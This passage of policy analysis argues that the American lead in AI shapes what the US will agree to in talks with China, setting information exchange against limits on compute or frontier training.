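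There is still some direct evidence that the lead matters. Bessent said that the United States could talk because it was ahead, and Trump cited the need to stay ahead when he resisted new guardrails in September. Bessent may have been reassuring Americans who dislike any talks with China, so his remark isn't proof of the administration's motives. But the two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of agreement. A government with a comfortable lead can exchange warnings and testing methods without reducing that lead, and may still refuse a limit that would reduce it.

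No agreement so far has reduced American compute or slowed American research. China has not publicly offered to limit its frontier training if the United States does the same, so the US government has never had to respond to such an offer.
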